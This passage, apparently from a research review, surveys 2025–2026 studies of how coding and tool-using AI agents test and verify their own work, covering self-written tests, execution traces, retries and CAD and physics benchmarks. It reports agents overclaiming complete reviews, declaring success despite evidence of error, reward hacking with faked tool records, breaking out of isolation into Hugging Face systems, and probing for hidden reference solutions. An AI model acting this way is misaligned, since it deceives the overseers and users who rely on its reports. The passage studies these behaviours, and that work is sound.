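These experiments all used tests that came with the benchmark, but an agent at work often has none and writes its own. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models write ten tests for each problem from its description and then debug their programs against them. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 77% and 90% of the tests' expected outputs were right, but only 44% to 59% of the test suites were free of errors. GPT-4o got about 90% of the outputs right. If its mistakes had been independent, only about a third of its suites would have been free of errors, but 59% were, because the mistakes clustered on certain problems.

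A single wrong test can lead a model to break a correct program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first drafts solved 89.0% of the problems in an extended version of HumanEval. After two rounds of repair with detailed test feedback, it solved 94.5% when the tests came from the benchmark and 79.3% when it had written them itself. Some correct programs had failed a wrong test, and the model had changed them to pass it.

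How often this happens depends on how many first drafts were correct, as Bayes' rule predicts. On the easy benchmarks most were, so a failure on a self-written test was more likely to mean a bad test than a bad program. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, more drafts were wrong, so more of the failures reflected real bugs. GPT-4o's score there rose from 46.0% to 49.1% after two rounds in which it was told only that a program had failed, and to 48.0% when it was also given the details. When a test is wrong, the verdict alone is misleading, and the details add an incorrect expected output for the model to match.

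Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried keeping the test inputs but discarding the expected outputs, the part of a test that models most often get wrong. The software ran the program on each input and recorded the variables before and after each block of code. The model then decided from these intermediate states whether anything looked wrong, without knowing whether the test had passed. GPT-4o rose from 76.5% to 79.1% on an extended version of MBPP, while detailed feedback from its own tests had left it at 76.5%. But the method isn't dependable, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 89.0% to 87.2% on extended HumanEval.

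Models write worse tests when they read the faulty program first. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) compared tests that models wrote from buggy code with tests they wrote from the fixed code. The buggy code led to substantially more tests that the faulty behaviour would pass. The effect tended to be larger in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The same problem occurred with the 48 mm bracket, where the agent built its own misreading into the test.

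### Why a failed test reveals so little

Some errors are much easier to repair than others. In Arimbur's experiment on HumanEval, models eventually fixed about 77% of programs that used an undefined name and 66% of those with invalid syntax, but only about 45% of those that ran normally and returned a wrong answer. Programmers call this last kind of error an assertion failure, after the statement in a test that asserts what the result should be.

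Adnan and Kuhn (2026) offer an explanation in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*. If a function that should add up the even numbers in a list reads past the end of the list, Python stops and reports the line, which is usually close to the fault. Reading past the end breaks a rule of the language, so Python can detect the error without any information about what the programmer intended. If the function adds up the odd numbers instead, it breaks no rule and returns a total. The mistake shows up only when the test compares that total with the expected value. The error message then gives the line of the test that made the comparison, which is the same wherever the fault is in the function.

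They put the difference in bits. If one of 32 lines is faulty and each is equally likely, finding it takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Write *L* for the faulty line, *τ* for the full trace of the run, *y* for the value the program returns and *b* for the verdict. Each is computed from the one before, so the data-processing inequality gives

*I*(*L*;*b*) ≤ *I*(*L*;*y*) ≤ *I*(*L*;*τ*).

The verdict is either pass or fail, so it provides at most one bit of information, and it provides the full bit only if both outcomes are equally likely.

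In practice it usually carries far less. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate edits, exactly one of them correct, and the model tries one at random. Identifying the correct edit takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. With probability 1/1,000 the edit passes and the model gets all 10 bits at once. Otherwise it has ruled out one candidate and still has 999, which is worth about 0.0014 bits. The average is

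0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits per attempt.

A test that split the candidates in half would yield a whole bit, and ten of those would be enough. (Real models don't edit at random. Most of their guidance comes from what they already know about programs.)

A trace saves the model computation, as with the factors of 8,051. A model that has the program and the failing input could in principle work out every intermediate value itself, but small error rates add up over many steps. Adnan and Kuhn point out that a model that simulates each step correctly 98% of the time gets through 50 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. The expected output, by contrast, records what somebody wants, so running the program can't supply it.

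### Traces against fresh samples

Adnan and Kuhn tested whether real traces help. They first ran an ordinary repair loop, in which a model wrote one draft and then made up to five repairs using error messages. They used four Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Assertion failures accounted for 79% of the tasks still unsolved on BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks that draw on many software libraries), 93% on LiveCodeBench and 100% on HumanEval.

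They then let each model write up to six more programs for each of these hard cases. The model either wrote fresh programs without feedback or repeated the repair loop with values from the failing run added to the program as comments. For example, a line that updates a total would show the values the total had taken. With the traces, the model also saw the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. One version of the loop gave it the trace of the first failing test, and another gave it the traces of all visible failing tests. The table counts solved cases, pooled over the four models.

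| Benchmark | Unsolved cases | Six fresh samples | One trace | All traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 | 299 | 261 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 | 22 | 20 |

On BigCodeBench, repair with one trace fixed 29.5% of the cases and fresh sampling fixed 22.4%, and the trace did better for every model. The paper's abstract and conclusion give 26.7% for the trace without explaining what that figure counts, but 29.5% is the better figure to use because it matches both the counts and the overall accuracy in the results table. The 26.7% may be the share repaired within five programs, since the abstract mentions five further generations, but the 22.4% beside it comes from six. The 26.7% can't be the share repaired after the loop's first program, which the model writes before it sees any trace, because that would be about 20%.

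The gain is modest either way. On all of BigCodeBench, accuracy was 78.4% with one trace and 76.8% with fresh samples, and each configuration ran only once. HumanEval has too few cases to separate the methods. On LiveCodeBench, fresh sampling scored higher, but not significantly (*p* = 0.31).

The advantage of a trace over fresh samples on BigCodeBench grew with model size. Fresh samples solved 26% of the problems the smallest model had left unsolved and 16% of the largest model's, while retries with one trace solved between 27% and 33% at every size. Larger models leave harder problems unsolved, and a capable model that starts again tends to write the same wrong program. Models also resubmitted identical code, the habit Verma had observed, in 8% of BigCodeBench retries with a trace, compared with 28% with ordinary error messages.

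LiveCodeBench is a harder case for traces. Some of its tests are hidden, so the model learns only that a hidden test failed and gets no trace of it. Its problems also require finding an algorithm. To separate these two factors, Adnan and Kuhn rescored the runs on the public tests alone, which the model could see. Ordinary repair passed those tests in 27.8% of cases, repair with one trace in 28.5% and repair with all traces in 26.5%, so hidden tests aren't the only difficulty. Adnan and Kuhn think that competition programs usually fail because of a wrong algorithm or a misread condition. In those cases, the trace accurately shows the program doing what its author intended. This is plausible, but they didn't classify the failures by cause.

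Showing more traces didn't help, and it made requests longer. One trace lengthened each request by 15 to 21%, so it had to cut the number of requests by 13 to 17% to keep the total length from rising. It cut requests by 16% on BigCodeBench and 30% on HumanEval, but only 3% on LiveCodeBench. Showing all the traces never cut requests enough to offset the added length.

*From Guessing to Seeing* (Wu, 2026) reports stronger results from TraceRepair, a system that correctly fixed 392 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of bugs from real Java projects. TraceRepair has a group of agents check one another's patches against recorded variable values. Wu explains that it uses a group because a single model reading a trace tends to commit to one explanation and write a patch that fits the tests by coincidence. The 392 fixes therefore reflect the cross-checking as well as the traces.

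The evidence suggests that feedback helps most when a reliable test exposes a failing input and the model had the right idea but made a mistake in implementing it. If the model has misread the task, starting again works better than repairing the code, and asking for clarification works better still. The same should hold for the pump bracket. A map of the simulated stress can show an agent which corner is overloaded, much as a trace shows which variable went wrong, but it can't show that the customer wanted a depth of 40 mm.

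### Newer models on real repositories

Most of these experiments used small or old models on short exercises. But Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, tested three agents on 200 real bug reports from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from open-source Python projects. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex (now the name of OpenAI's coding agent) used GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each agent worked on every bug under two conditions. In one, it could run code without limit. In the other, it was told not to run tests or project scripts, and the project's dependencies were not installed.

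Running code made little difference. The two commercial agents' solve rates averaged 1.25 percentage points higher with execution than without, and OpenCode solved the same number of bugs either way. None of the differences was significant. Claude Code used less than half as much text without execution as with it. Some agents tried to run tests anyway, so Lin and colleagues repeated one comparison with the test commands blocked, and Claude Code solved 63 of 100 bugs instead of 67.

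That doesn't show that execution is useless. Only one of the six comparisons was precise enough to rule out a difference of five points. The bugs and their fixes are also public, so they may have been in the models' training data, although the patches written with and without execution were rarely identical. The agents needed little help finding the fault, since they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time without running anything, and the commercial agents finished 54 to 66% of cases in a single edit.

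Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, changed only the instructions about writing new tests, on 500 SWE-bench tasks. By default, GPT-5.2 wrote test files in 2.4% of tasks and solved 359. It also solved 359 when the prompt asked for new tests, but 27 tasks went from unsolved to solved and 27 from solved to unsolved. Kimi K2 Thinking, which normally wrote tests for nearly every task, solved 304 instead of 317 when the prompt discouraged them, and its input text fell by half. The drop in solved tasks could be chance, but the data are also compatible with a true loss of six percentage points. The test files contained far more statements that print a value than statements that check one, so the agents used them largely to see what the program did.

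Neither experiment included a model released in 2026, so the benefit of running code may have changed since. When the two commercial agents that Lin and colleagues tested failed the official tests, their patches had already passed the agents' own tests in 81 to 100% of cases.

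## Audits of recorded runs: how often agents' own checks are right

Most of the failed patches in Lin and colleagues' experiment had passed the agents' own tests. That figure leaves out the patches that worked, so it can't be used to estimate how often a patch that passes is correct. That estimate requires both right and wrong solutions, each judged by the agent and by a hidden evaluator. Luo and colleagues collected such paired judgments in September 2026 from recorded runs of ten terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a command line.

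### Grading the first complete solution

The tasks came from TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line jobs, each with an official grading program. Ten language models each attempted every job three times in the same simple harness, which doesn't tell the model to test its work.

An agent keeps changing its work, so Luo and colleagues had to decide which version to grade. Three language models, without access to the official grade, read each recording and marked the earliest command after which the work was complete enough to hand in, whether or not it was correct. They also noted whether the agent then checked that version, and what the checks showed before the agent changed anything. Luo and colleagues then replayed the agent's commands up to the marked point in a fresh copy of the environment and ran the official grader on the result. The replay worked for 98% of the solutions they tried.

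In one run, the agent had to complete a proof in the proof assistant Coq that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*. The audit graded the agent's first version without gaps, which the official grader rejected. Without knowing this, the agent ran the Coq compiler and got an error on line 13. It corrected the faulty step, compiled the file again without errors and stopped. The audit counts this as a wrong solution that the agent detected and repaired.

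The agents checked 99.53% of their first complete solutions. Luo and colleagues counted only checks that gathered outside evidence, such as by running the program or opening the output file, and ignored remarks that the work looked right. When the checks flagged an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But they flagged only 61.43% of the wrong solutions. Most of the other wrong solutions passed, so only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct.

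Solutions that passed the agents' own checks were correct about half the time, compared with 31.93% of all first solutions. That is close to the result Bayes' rule gave for the imaginary check that passes 90% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones. When the agents did detect errors, they repaired only 49.36% of them.

The table gives percentages for five of the models and the average of all ten.

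| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Passed solutions correct | Detected errors repaired | Final solution correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 70 | 30 | 24 | 27 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20 | 72 | 44 | 25 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41 | 49 | 56 | 68 | 77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 50 | 64 | 75 | 79 |
| Opus 4.8 | 49 | 58 | 67 | 71 | 78 |
| Average of all ten | 32 | 61 | 52 | 49 | 57 |

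The four models with the most correct first solutions detected the smallest shares of their own errors. A likely reason is that they make fewer crude mistakes that a compiler catches, so their remaining errors are harder to find. When these models judged their own work correct, they were still right more often than the other models, because more of their work was correct to begin with.

Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one, and by at least 14.6 points for every model. The audit had no comparison group that skipped the checks, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking. But the agents repaired many errors that the checks had just exposed, which is a good reason to keep running them.

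The 51.52% describes the first round of checking, not the work that agents finally hand in, as GPT-5.5's 29-point improvement shows. About 51% of its first solutions were wrong. Its checks exposed half of those, and it repaired three quarters of the ones exposed, which accounts for about 19 of the 29 points. The other 10 or so must come from wrong solutions that passed the first round of checks and that the agent later changed anyway.

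The judges also make mistakes. On 20 recordings with labels that people had reviewed and corrected, the three judges were right in 77% to 87% of cases, so the decimals in these averages mean little.

Luo and colleagues also tried to train models to check better. In their method, a small model writes the first solution, and a stronger model checks and repairs it. The small model learns only from the checking and repair, and only from runs that ended in a correct solution. A common alternative is to train the small model on complete runs by the stronger one, but it then learns to find the stronger model's mistakes, which may look nothing like its own. The new method raised the final accuracy of three Qwen3.5 models by 9.7 to 16.9 points, which was 4.5 to 8.6 points more than training on the stronger model's complete runs. The small models' first solutions also improved, although the training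 covered only the checking and repair.

### When a tool's reply does not match the system

The audit covered mistakes in the agents' own work. An agent can also go wrong because a tool returns bad information about what the tool did or found.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, put a layer of software between six models and simulated tools for tasks such as booking travel and trading shares. The layer introduced at most one fault per run. Some faults produced an explicit error because a tool timed out, was missing or no longer accepted an input under its old name. In other runs, the tool call succeeded but the layer altered the returned data, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

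Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the comparison runs in which the call had worked properly, so part of the 58.8% may reflect general suspicion. Some of the wrong values, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold, contradicted information the agent already had.

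Kraishan told two Claude models to check after every call whether the result was as expected, but they flagged about 60% of wrong values with or without this instruction. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than standard models from the same families. They changed their next action more often but recovered no more often. These figures depend on what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counts as having missed it.

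Code editing can produce a similar mismatch even when the tool works correctly. Suppose an agent reads a file, someone inserts a line near the top, and the agent then asks the editor to replace lines 40 to 52. The editor replaces those lines and reports success, but they are no longer the lines the agent meant. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested this with 640 prepared edits to Python files. After a shift of one line, edits by line number damaged 99.1% of the files without raising an error. Edits that quoted the exact code to be replaced were never applied in the wrong place, because the software refused to act when it could not find a unique match, so the agent would know the edit had failed and could try again.

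Tools sometimes carry out only part of a request but report full success. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) gives the example of an invoice that exists in a database but lacks some required fields. A check that confirms only that the invoice exists will pass it. The agent has to compare every field with what the task requires, so someone has to write a check for each task.

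Conversely, an action can take effect even though the agent receives an error. A payment server may charge a customer and then lose the connection before confirming the charge. The agent sees a timeout, and if it retries, the customer pays twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated lost confirmations in 12 business workflows and found that plain retrying duplicated the action in 53.33% of trials. Both language models were small, and the retrying was a fixed rule in the harness, so the figure reflects the rule more than the judgement of current agents. On the five workflows where nothing in the service blocked a repeat, the rule produced a duplicate every time.

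### Why looking again is not always enough

Stronger models usually look before they retry. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on six simulated services, with a hidden ledger that recorded every action that took effect. If a confirmation was lost but the agent could immediately look up what had happened, the strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, and the weaker ones in 18%. (The instructions told them to perform every action exactly once.)

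The same models did much worse when the timed-out request was still on its way. In 56% of episodes, they looked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests took effect. When the network delivered a request twice, the rate was 74%.

Li proves that no number of queries can solve the first of these problems, with an argument much like the one about the two aluminium plates. Suppose the original request never takes effect in one world, and takes effect after a delay *δ* in another. In the first world, the agent is guaranteed to finish the job within a time *T*, which it can only do by resending the request. Let *λ* be the lag before a completed action shows up in a query. If *δ* is longer than *T* + *λ*, every query the agent makes before resending returns the same answer in both worlds, so it resends in the second world too and the action happens twice.

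Waiting solves the problem only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, and few do. In Li's tests with delays of up to two hours, even waiting an hour per episode worked less well than changing the services so that every request could carry an idempotency key. The server carries out requests with the same key only once. Agents used the keys in 98% of episodes, and the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent left the key off its first request or changed it when retrying.

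The agent can't tell from the key whether its first command arrived, but the key makes resending safe either way. With physical equipment, this solves only part of the problem. A pump can ignore a repeated command that carries the same key, but the key is no evidence that the liquid reached the vial.

Checking the true state brings large gains when that state is visible. Mansoor and colleagues compared an agent that retried without looking with one whose software first checked whether the action had already taken effect. At the highest fault rate, the check cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. On the first task, which included sending a customer exactly one welcome message, it also raised the success rate from 64% to 100%. In a separate comparison, an agent that checked and never retried did about as well as one that checked and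 retried if necessary, so most of the benefit seems to come from the check.

That study was small, with one model, two simulated tasks and 25 runs per condition, and the comparison agent was prompted not to look before retrying. A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) gave agents from three model families a way to verify the end state, which reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points, though the benefit varied strongly between models.

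### What agents report when they finish

Li's agents reported that the task was complete in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action. Some of them could not have detected the duplicate, whereas an agent that misreports its own actions already has the record of them in its conversation.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files, for example to vet mathematical proofs or audit the security of a billing service. Every collection was small enough for the model to take in at once. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else in the collection. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

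An incomplete review does little harm if the reader knows about the gap, but the final report was misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and it was no lower for more capable models.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents missed 58.2% of them in runs where they falsely claimed a complete review, compared with 32.4% in runs where they had opened every file. In runs where agents admitted that their review was incomplete, they missed 76.8%, but readers had a warning. When an experiment required agents to hand parts of the review to helper agents, they covered more files, but for every model, at least 83% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

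These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. It is harder to dispute that the behaviour occurs, because the tool records show which files the agents opened.

Agents also overlook evidence they have already collected. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared in the record before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 31% of all 95 runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the team changed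 its next step but kept the false belief that had led to the previous one.

In an extreme case, a run from a simulated software company, the agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Checking who had received the message would have revealed the mistake.

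The percentages from the 95 runs are less certain than those from the other audits because a language model did all the labelling, and nobody measured how well its labels agreed with those of human readers. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often successful teams also ignore contrary evidence.

### Satisfying the check instead of the task

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for claiming a review is complete when it isn't. If the grader sees only the final report, a model that admits to unread files may score lower than one that claims to have read them all. They did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed graders of this kind for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI later reduced those claims by rewarding admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still claimed a complete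 review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs.

When the grader is a test suite, the corresponding shortcut is reward hacking. Smyth and colleagues cite two reports on this by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In one, METR found more cheating on its hardest tasks, where doing the work takes the most effort. The other covers an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a program that scored them. The agents were supposed to run in isolation. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the incident contained clearly faked records of tool use.

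Faked records can also mislead auditors who only read the transcript. Luo and colleagues' method reduces this risk by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh environment, where a command that never did what the transcript shows would not produce the claimed result.

Cheating might also spread between agents, which would weaken the common safeguard of having one agent check another's work. A checker that has seen its teammate cheat might become more likely to take the same shortcut, and both agents' checks could then fail together. If so, it might help to show the checker only the finished work. None of the audits described here tested whether cheating spreads this way or whether hiding the other agent's methods helps.

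### Graders with gaps of their own

Weak test suites also let honest mistakes through, as happened with the rounding function in Stroebl and colleagues' study. Althoubi points out that a test that never runs the damaged part of a file will still pass after a misplaced edit. In a review of earlier work, Wang and colleagues note that stronger test suites change which solutions pass. Even a thorough suite covers only part of what a project's maintainers want. A patch can pass every test and still be unacceptable, for instance because it duplicates existing code or is too tangled to maintain.

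The hidden evaluators in these audits can also be wrong. TerminalBench's official graders are themselves programs, and Luo and colleagues did not measure how often they make mistakes. The true share of correct solutions among those that passed the agents' checks is lower than 51.52% if the graders accept some wrong solutions, and higher if they reject some correct ones, perhaps over a detail that the task description never mentioned.

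The tasks were also entirely digital. To grade the Coq proof, a program can run the proof checker on the agent's actual file. A similar grader for the pump bracket could only measure the drawing or run another simulation, which might also treat the bolts as rigid. The audits measure how well agents' checks predict a better program's result, but not how well they predict the result of a load test. Their accuracy against load tests could be higher or lower, and it can't be estimated from pass rates on command-line tasks.

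Li's ledger was complete because the simulated services ran entirely in software, which can record every charge and message it produces. A workshop has no equivalent record. If the milling machine's controller stops responding halfway through cutting the bracket, its log may show which commands it received, but someone has to measure the metal to find out how much the cutter removed.

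## Benchmarks with exact measurement: agents that design parts and write physics code

CAD software measures a digital solid exactly, so researchers can grade an agent's claims about a shape without relying on an incomplete test suite or another model's assessment. Rodrigues and colleagues used such measurements to count how often agents report "done" when the part is wrong.

### Measuring the part before claiming success

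The benchmark has 13 tasks, ranging from a plain washer to a stepped shaft and a plate with counterbored holes, which have a wider recess for the bolt head. In two of them, the agent changes existing code. The requirements become 122 checks on the computed solid, covering properties such as lengths, hole positions, volume and centre of mass, each with a published tolerance. In each condition, four models attempted every task three times, for a total of 156 attempts.

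In the single-shot condition, the agent wrote its code once, without any feedback from running it. In the tool-use condition, the harness ran the code and returned the solid's overall dimensions, volume and centre of mass, and the radius, position and length of every cylindrical surface. It returned no target values and no verdict, so the agent itself had to compare the measurements with the request. Under a measure-then-claim rule, the harness rejected a claim of DONE if it came in the same message as new code. It then sent the measurements and told the agent to review them before repeating the claim or correcting the code.

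Silent failures fell from 22 of 156 attempts (14.1%) to 5 (3.2%), and the share of "done" claims that were true rose from 64% to 96%. The table gives percentages of attempts for each model.

| Model | Correct, single-shot | Correct, measured | Silent failures, single-shot | Silent failures, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | 62 | 21 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
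| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36 | 54 | 18 | 5 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 85 | 95 | 8 | 5 |

The rise from 64% to 96% overstates how useful the measurements were. Of the 153 single-shot claims, 33 were about code that produced no valid solid, which the agent would have discovered by running the code. Among claims about valid solids, 98 of 120 (82%) were true in the single-shot condition and 121 of 126 (96%) were true in the tool-use condition.

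Some agents saw evidence of a mistake and claimed success anyway. For example, DeepSeek built a flanged bushing (a sleeve with a collar) whose bore should have run through all 30 mm but stopped after 15 mm. The harness reported the 15 mm depth. In its last message, the agent noted that the bore was half the required length but still ended with DONE, at a stated confidence of 60%.

Rodrigues and colleagues also split the work between a planner, a coder and a checker, with the same model in all three roles. The checker received the same measurements and decided whether to accept the part. There were only 4 silent failures, but the checker also rejected 11 correct parts. It accepted 89 parts, compared with 126 claims in the tool-use condition. This setup built a correct part in 62% of attempts, no more often than a single shot did. In most failures the coder never produced a valid solid, possibly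 because it received the checker's comments instead of the raw output from its code.

### What removing the rule proves

The harness both supplied measurements and refused early claims. To separate the two effects, Rodrigues and colleagues ran an ablation that kept the measurement feedback but dropped the rule refusing early claims. The agents produced 14 silent failures without the rule, compared with 5 with it (*p* = 0.056). If the rule had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 18 such experiments.

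That is weak evidence about silent failures, and the results differed between models. Removing the rule raised the count from 1 to 6 for Haiku, from 0 to 4 for Sonnet and from 2 to 4 for DeepSeek, but lowered it from 2 to 0 for Qwen. The Sonnet and Qwen runs without the rule were also done three months after those with it, and the later Sonnet runs used a different access service, so something else may have changed.

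The evidence about claims in general is much stronger. With the rule, 96% of "done" claims were true, compared with 68% without it. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a billion experiments. With the rule, 78% of attempts ended in a correct part, compared with 64% without it, which was also the single-shot rate.

Rodrigues and colleagues attribute the improvement to the rule rather than to the feedback, which is a little too strong. Without the rule, an agent that wrote DONE beside its first code finished before any measurements arrived, so the ablation partly compares agents that saw the measurements with agents that didn't. A safer conclusion is that offering measurements does little good if the agent can stop before reading them. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the measurements from the effect of a request to look again, since the refusal message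 contained both. A placebo like Verma's, here a refusal without measurements, would separate the two.

Following the rule takes little compute. The tool-use condition used about 13 times as much input text as the single-shot condition and twice as much output, but the total was still only a few thousand tokens (word fragments) per part.

### Mistakes in the grader

The grader also made mistakes, because its measurements were exact but incomplete. The original checks did not measure hole depth, so the grader accepted an 8 mm plate with holes only 5 mm deep. After an engineering review, Rodrigues and colleagues added checks for hole depth, bolt-hole spacing and centre of mass, then regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail, and none changed the other way. The original checks had missed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that collection.

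The practising engineer who scored some of the parts found errors in the opposite direction, mostly on the L-bracket with two possible depths. That task accounted for 13 of the 31 silent failures across all three conditions, and the engineer would have passed nine of them. Without the bracket, the single-shot agents had 16 silent failures in 144 attempts and the tool-use agents had 2, so the ambiguity did not create the difference between them. On the other tasks, the engineer accepted three parts that the grader had counted as silent failures, which would lower the main counts from 22 to 20 and from 5 to 4. (The engineer was a co-author but had written neither the tasks nor the grader.)

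Halving all the tolerances changed no verdict, because the wrong parts had large errors, with a missing recess or a hole on the wrong circle.

Other engineering benchmarks also contain errors of this kind. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tests whether models can build simulations of machines. The best commercial model found about as many human errors in the tasks and reference solutions as it made itself on the benchmark's first two levels.

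### How a finite element program works

The finite element method replaces a continuous object with a finite list of unknowns. For example, suppose an aluminium bar 200 mm long with a cross-section of 100 mm² is clamped at one end and pulled at the other with a force of 7,000 newtons. The program divides the bar into two elements, each 100 mm long, with points called nodes at their ends. It treats the movement of each node as an unknown and assumes that the movement varies linearly between nodes. Each element then behaves like a spring of stiffness *k* = *EA*/*h*, where *E* is the stiffness of the metal (70,000 N/mm²), *A* is the cross-section and *h* is the element's length, so *k* is 70,000 newtons per millimetre. Balancing the forces at the two free nodes gives 2*ku*₁ − *ku*₂ = 0 and −*ku*₁ + *ku*₂ = 7,000, so *u*₁ = 0.1 mm and *u*₂ = 0.2 mm. A real analysis does the same in three dimensions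 with thousands or millions of unknowns. It collects the coefficients in a grid called the stiffness matrix and calculates the stress from how far each element has stretched. If the metal can deform permanently, the program also has to apply the load in small steps and record how each element has deformed so far.

### The best coder was not the best tester

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, asked 15 models to write programs of this kind. They built on *FEM-Bench* (2025), a benchmark at the level of a first graduate course, and added harder material such as permanently deforming metal, bending plates and vibrating structures. Each of the 17 tasks specifies one function in detail. A hidden evaluator runs the model's function on fixed inputs and compares its results with a reference program's. Each model attempted every task five times, for 85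 attempts per model, and wrote each answer in one go without running the code.

Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.1% of its programs correct. GPT-6 Astra got 82.4% right, and DeepSeek V4 Flash came last with 32.9%.

The models also wrote tests for the same functions. A test counted as successful only if it accepted the reference program and rejected every faulty version the researchers had prepared. GPT-6 Astra scored highest at 82.6%, while Fable scored only 49.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna came third at 74.3%, although it wrote correct programs only 54.1% of the time.

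The averages combine very different results from individual tasks. On the three plate-bending tasks, none of Fable's tests succeeded, while 65 to 75% of Astra's did. On two tasks about rubber-like materials, all of Fable's tests succeeded, but only 40 to 60% of Astra's did. A model's overall testing score is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will test a particular piece of code.

Hamdi and colleagues then let six of the models run and revise their code, in a minimal harness called SimpleAgent and in OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent. In preliminary runs, agents in OpenHands tried to find the reference programs outside their workspace, so the researchers isolated the workspace. In SimpleAgent, DeepSeek V4 Flash doubled its score to 65.9%, and Claude Opus 5 rose from 78.8% to 85.9%. These gains are much larger than those Lin and colleagues found for bug fixes in public Python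 projects, perhaps because numerical code is harder to judge by reading.

Running code did not always make the models more consistent. For each task, Hamdi and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed and the chance that all three would. A model that solves a task in three of its five attempts scores 100% on the first measure and 10% on the second. With SimpleAgent, Luna's chance of at least one success rose from 70.6% to 80.6%, but its chance of three successes stayed at about 38%. The second measure matters more to an engineer who runs an agent once and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

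### Six ways a self-check failed

In 249 of the runs, the agent checked its work in some way but submitted a program that the evaluator rejected. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the failed checks into six kinds, using three language models as judges and a fourth to settle the 145 cases where they disagreed. One run could show several kinds, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The sample includes only failed runs, so the shares don't show how often agents with correct programs checked them just as badly.

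The most common problem, in 73.1% of the runs, was limited test coverage. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for vibrating solids only on a cube lined up with the coordinate axes. Many terms in the equations become zero or one for such a cube, so mistakes in those terms have no effect. The program passed Sol's tests but failed on a mesh with distorted elements.

In 70.3% of the runs, the agent relied on generic consistency checks, which test properties that any sensible solution should have. On the same vibration task, GLM-5.2 confirmed that the stiffness matrix was symmetric and that moving the whole object without deforming it had the right effect, and took this as proof that the formulation was correct. But a wrong program can pass both checks. If the program for the aluminium bar used half the true cross-section, *k* would be half as large and the computed stretch would be 0.4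 mm instead of 0.2 mm, but the matrix would still be symmetric and shifting the whole bar sideways would still produce no force. More than half of the runs combined generic checks with limited coverage.

A check is more informative when somebody knows the right answer in advance. In *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents check their programs against exact solutions for small systems, known symmetries and formulas that hold in special cases. The agents then increased the numerical precision until the result stopped changing. All four models completed more tasks this way than with ordinary repair loops. However, the trial covered only five tasks, and people had written the expected answers. In the one case the paper describes in detail, a checklist written by people exposed a wrongly specified energy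 trap before the agent ran any physics tests.

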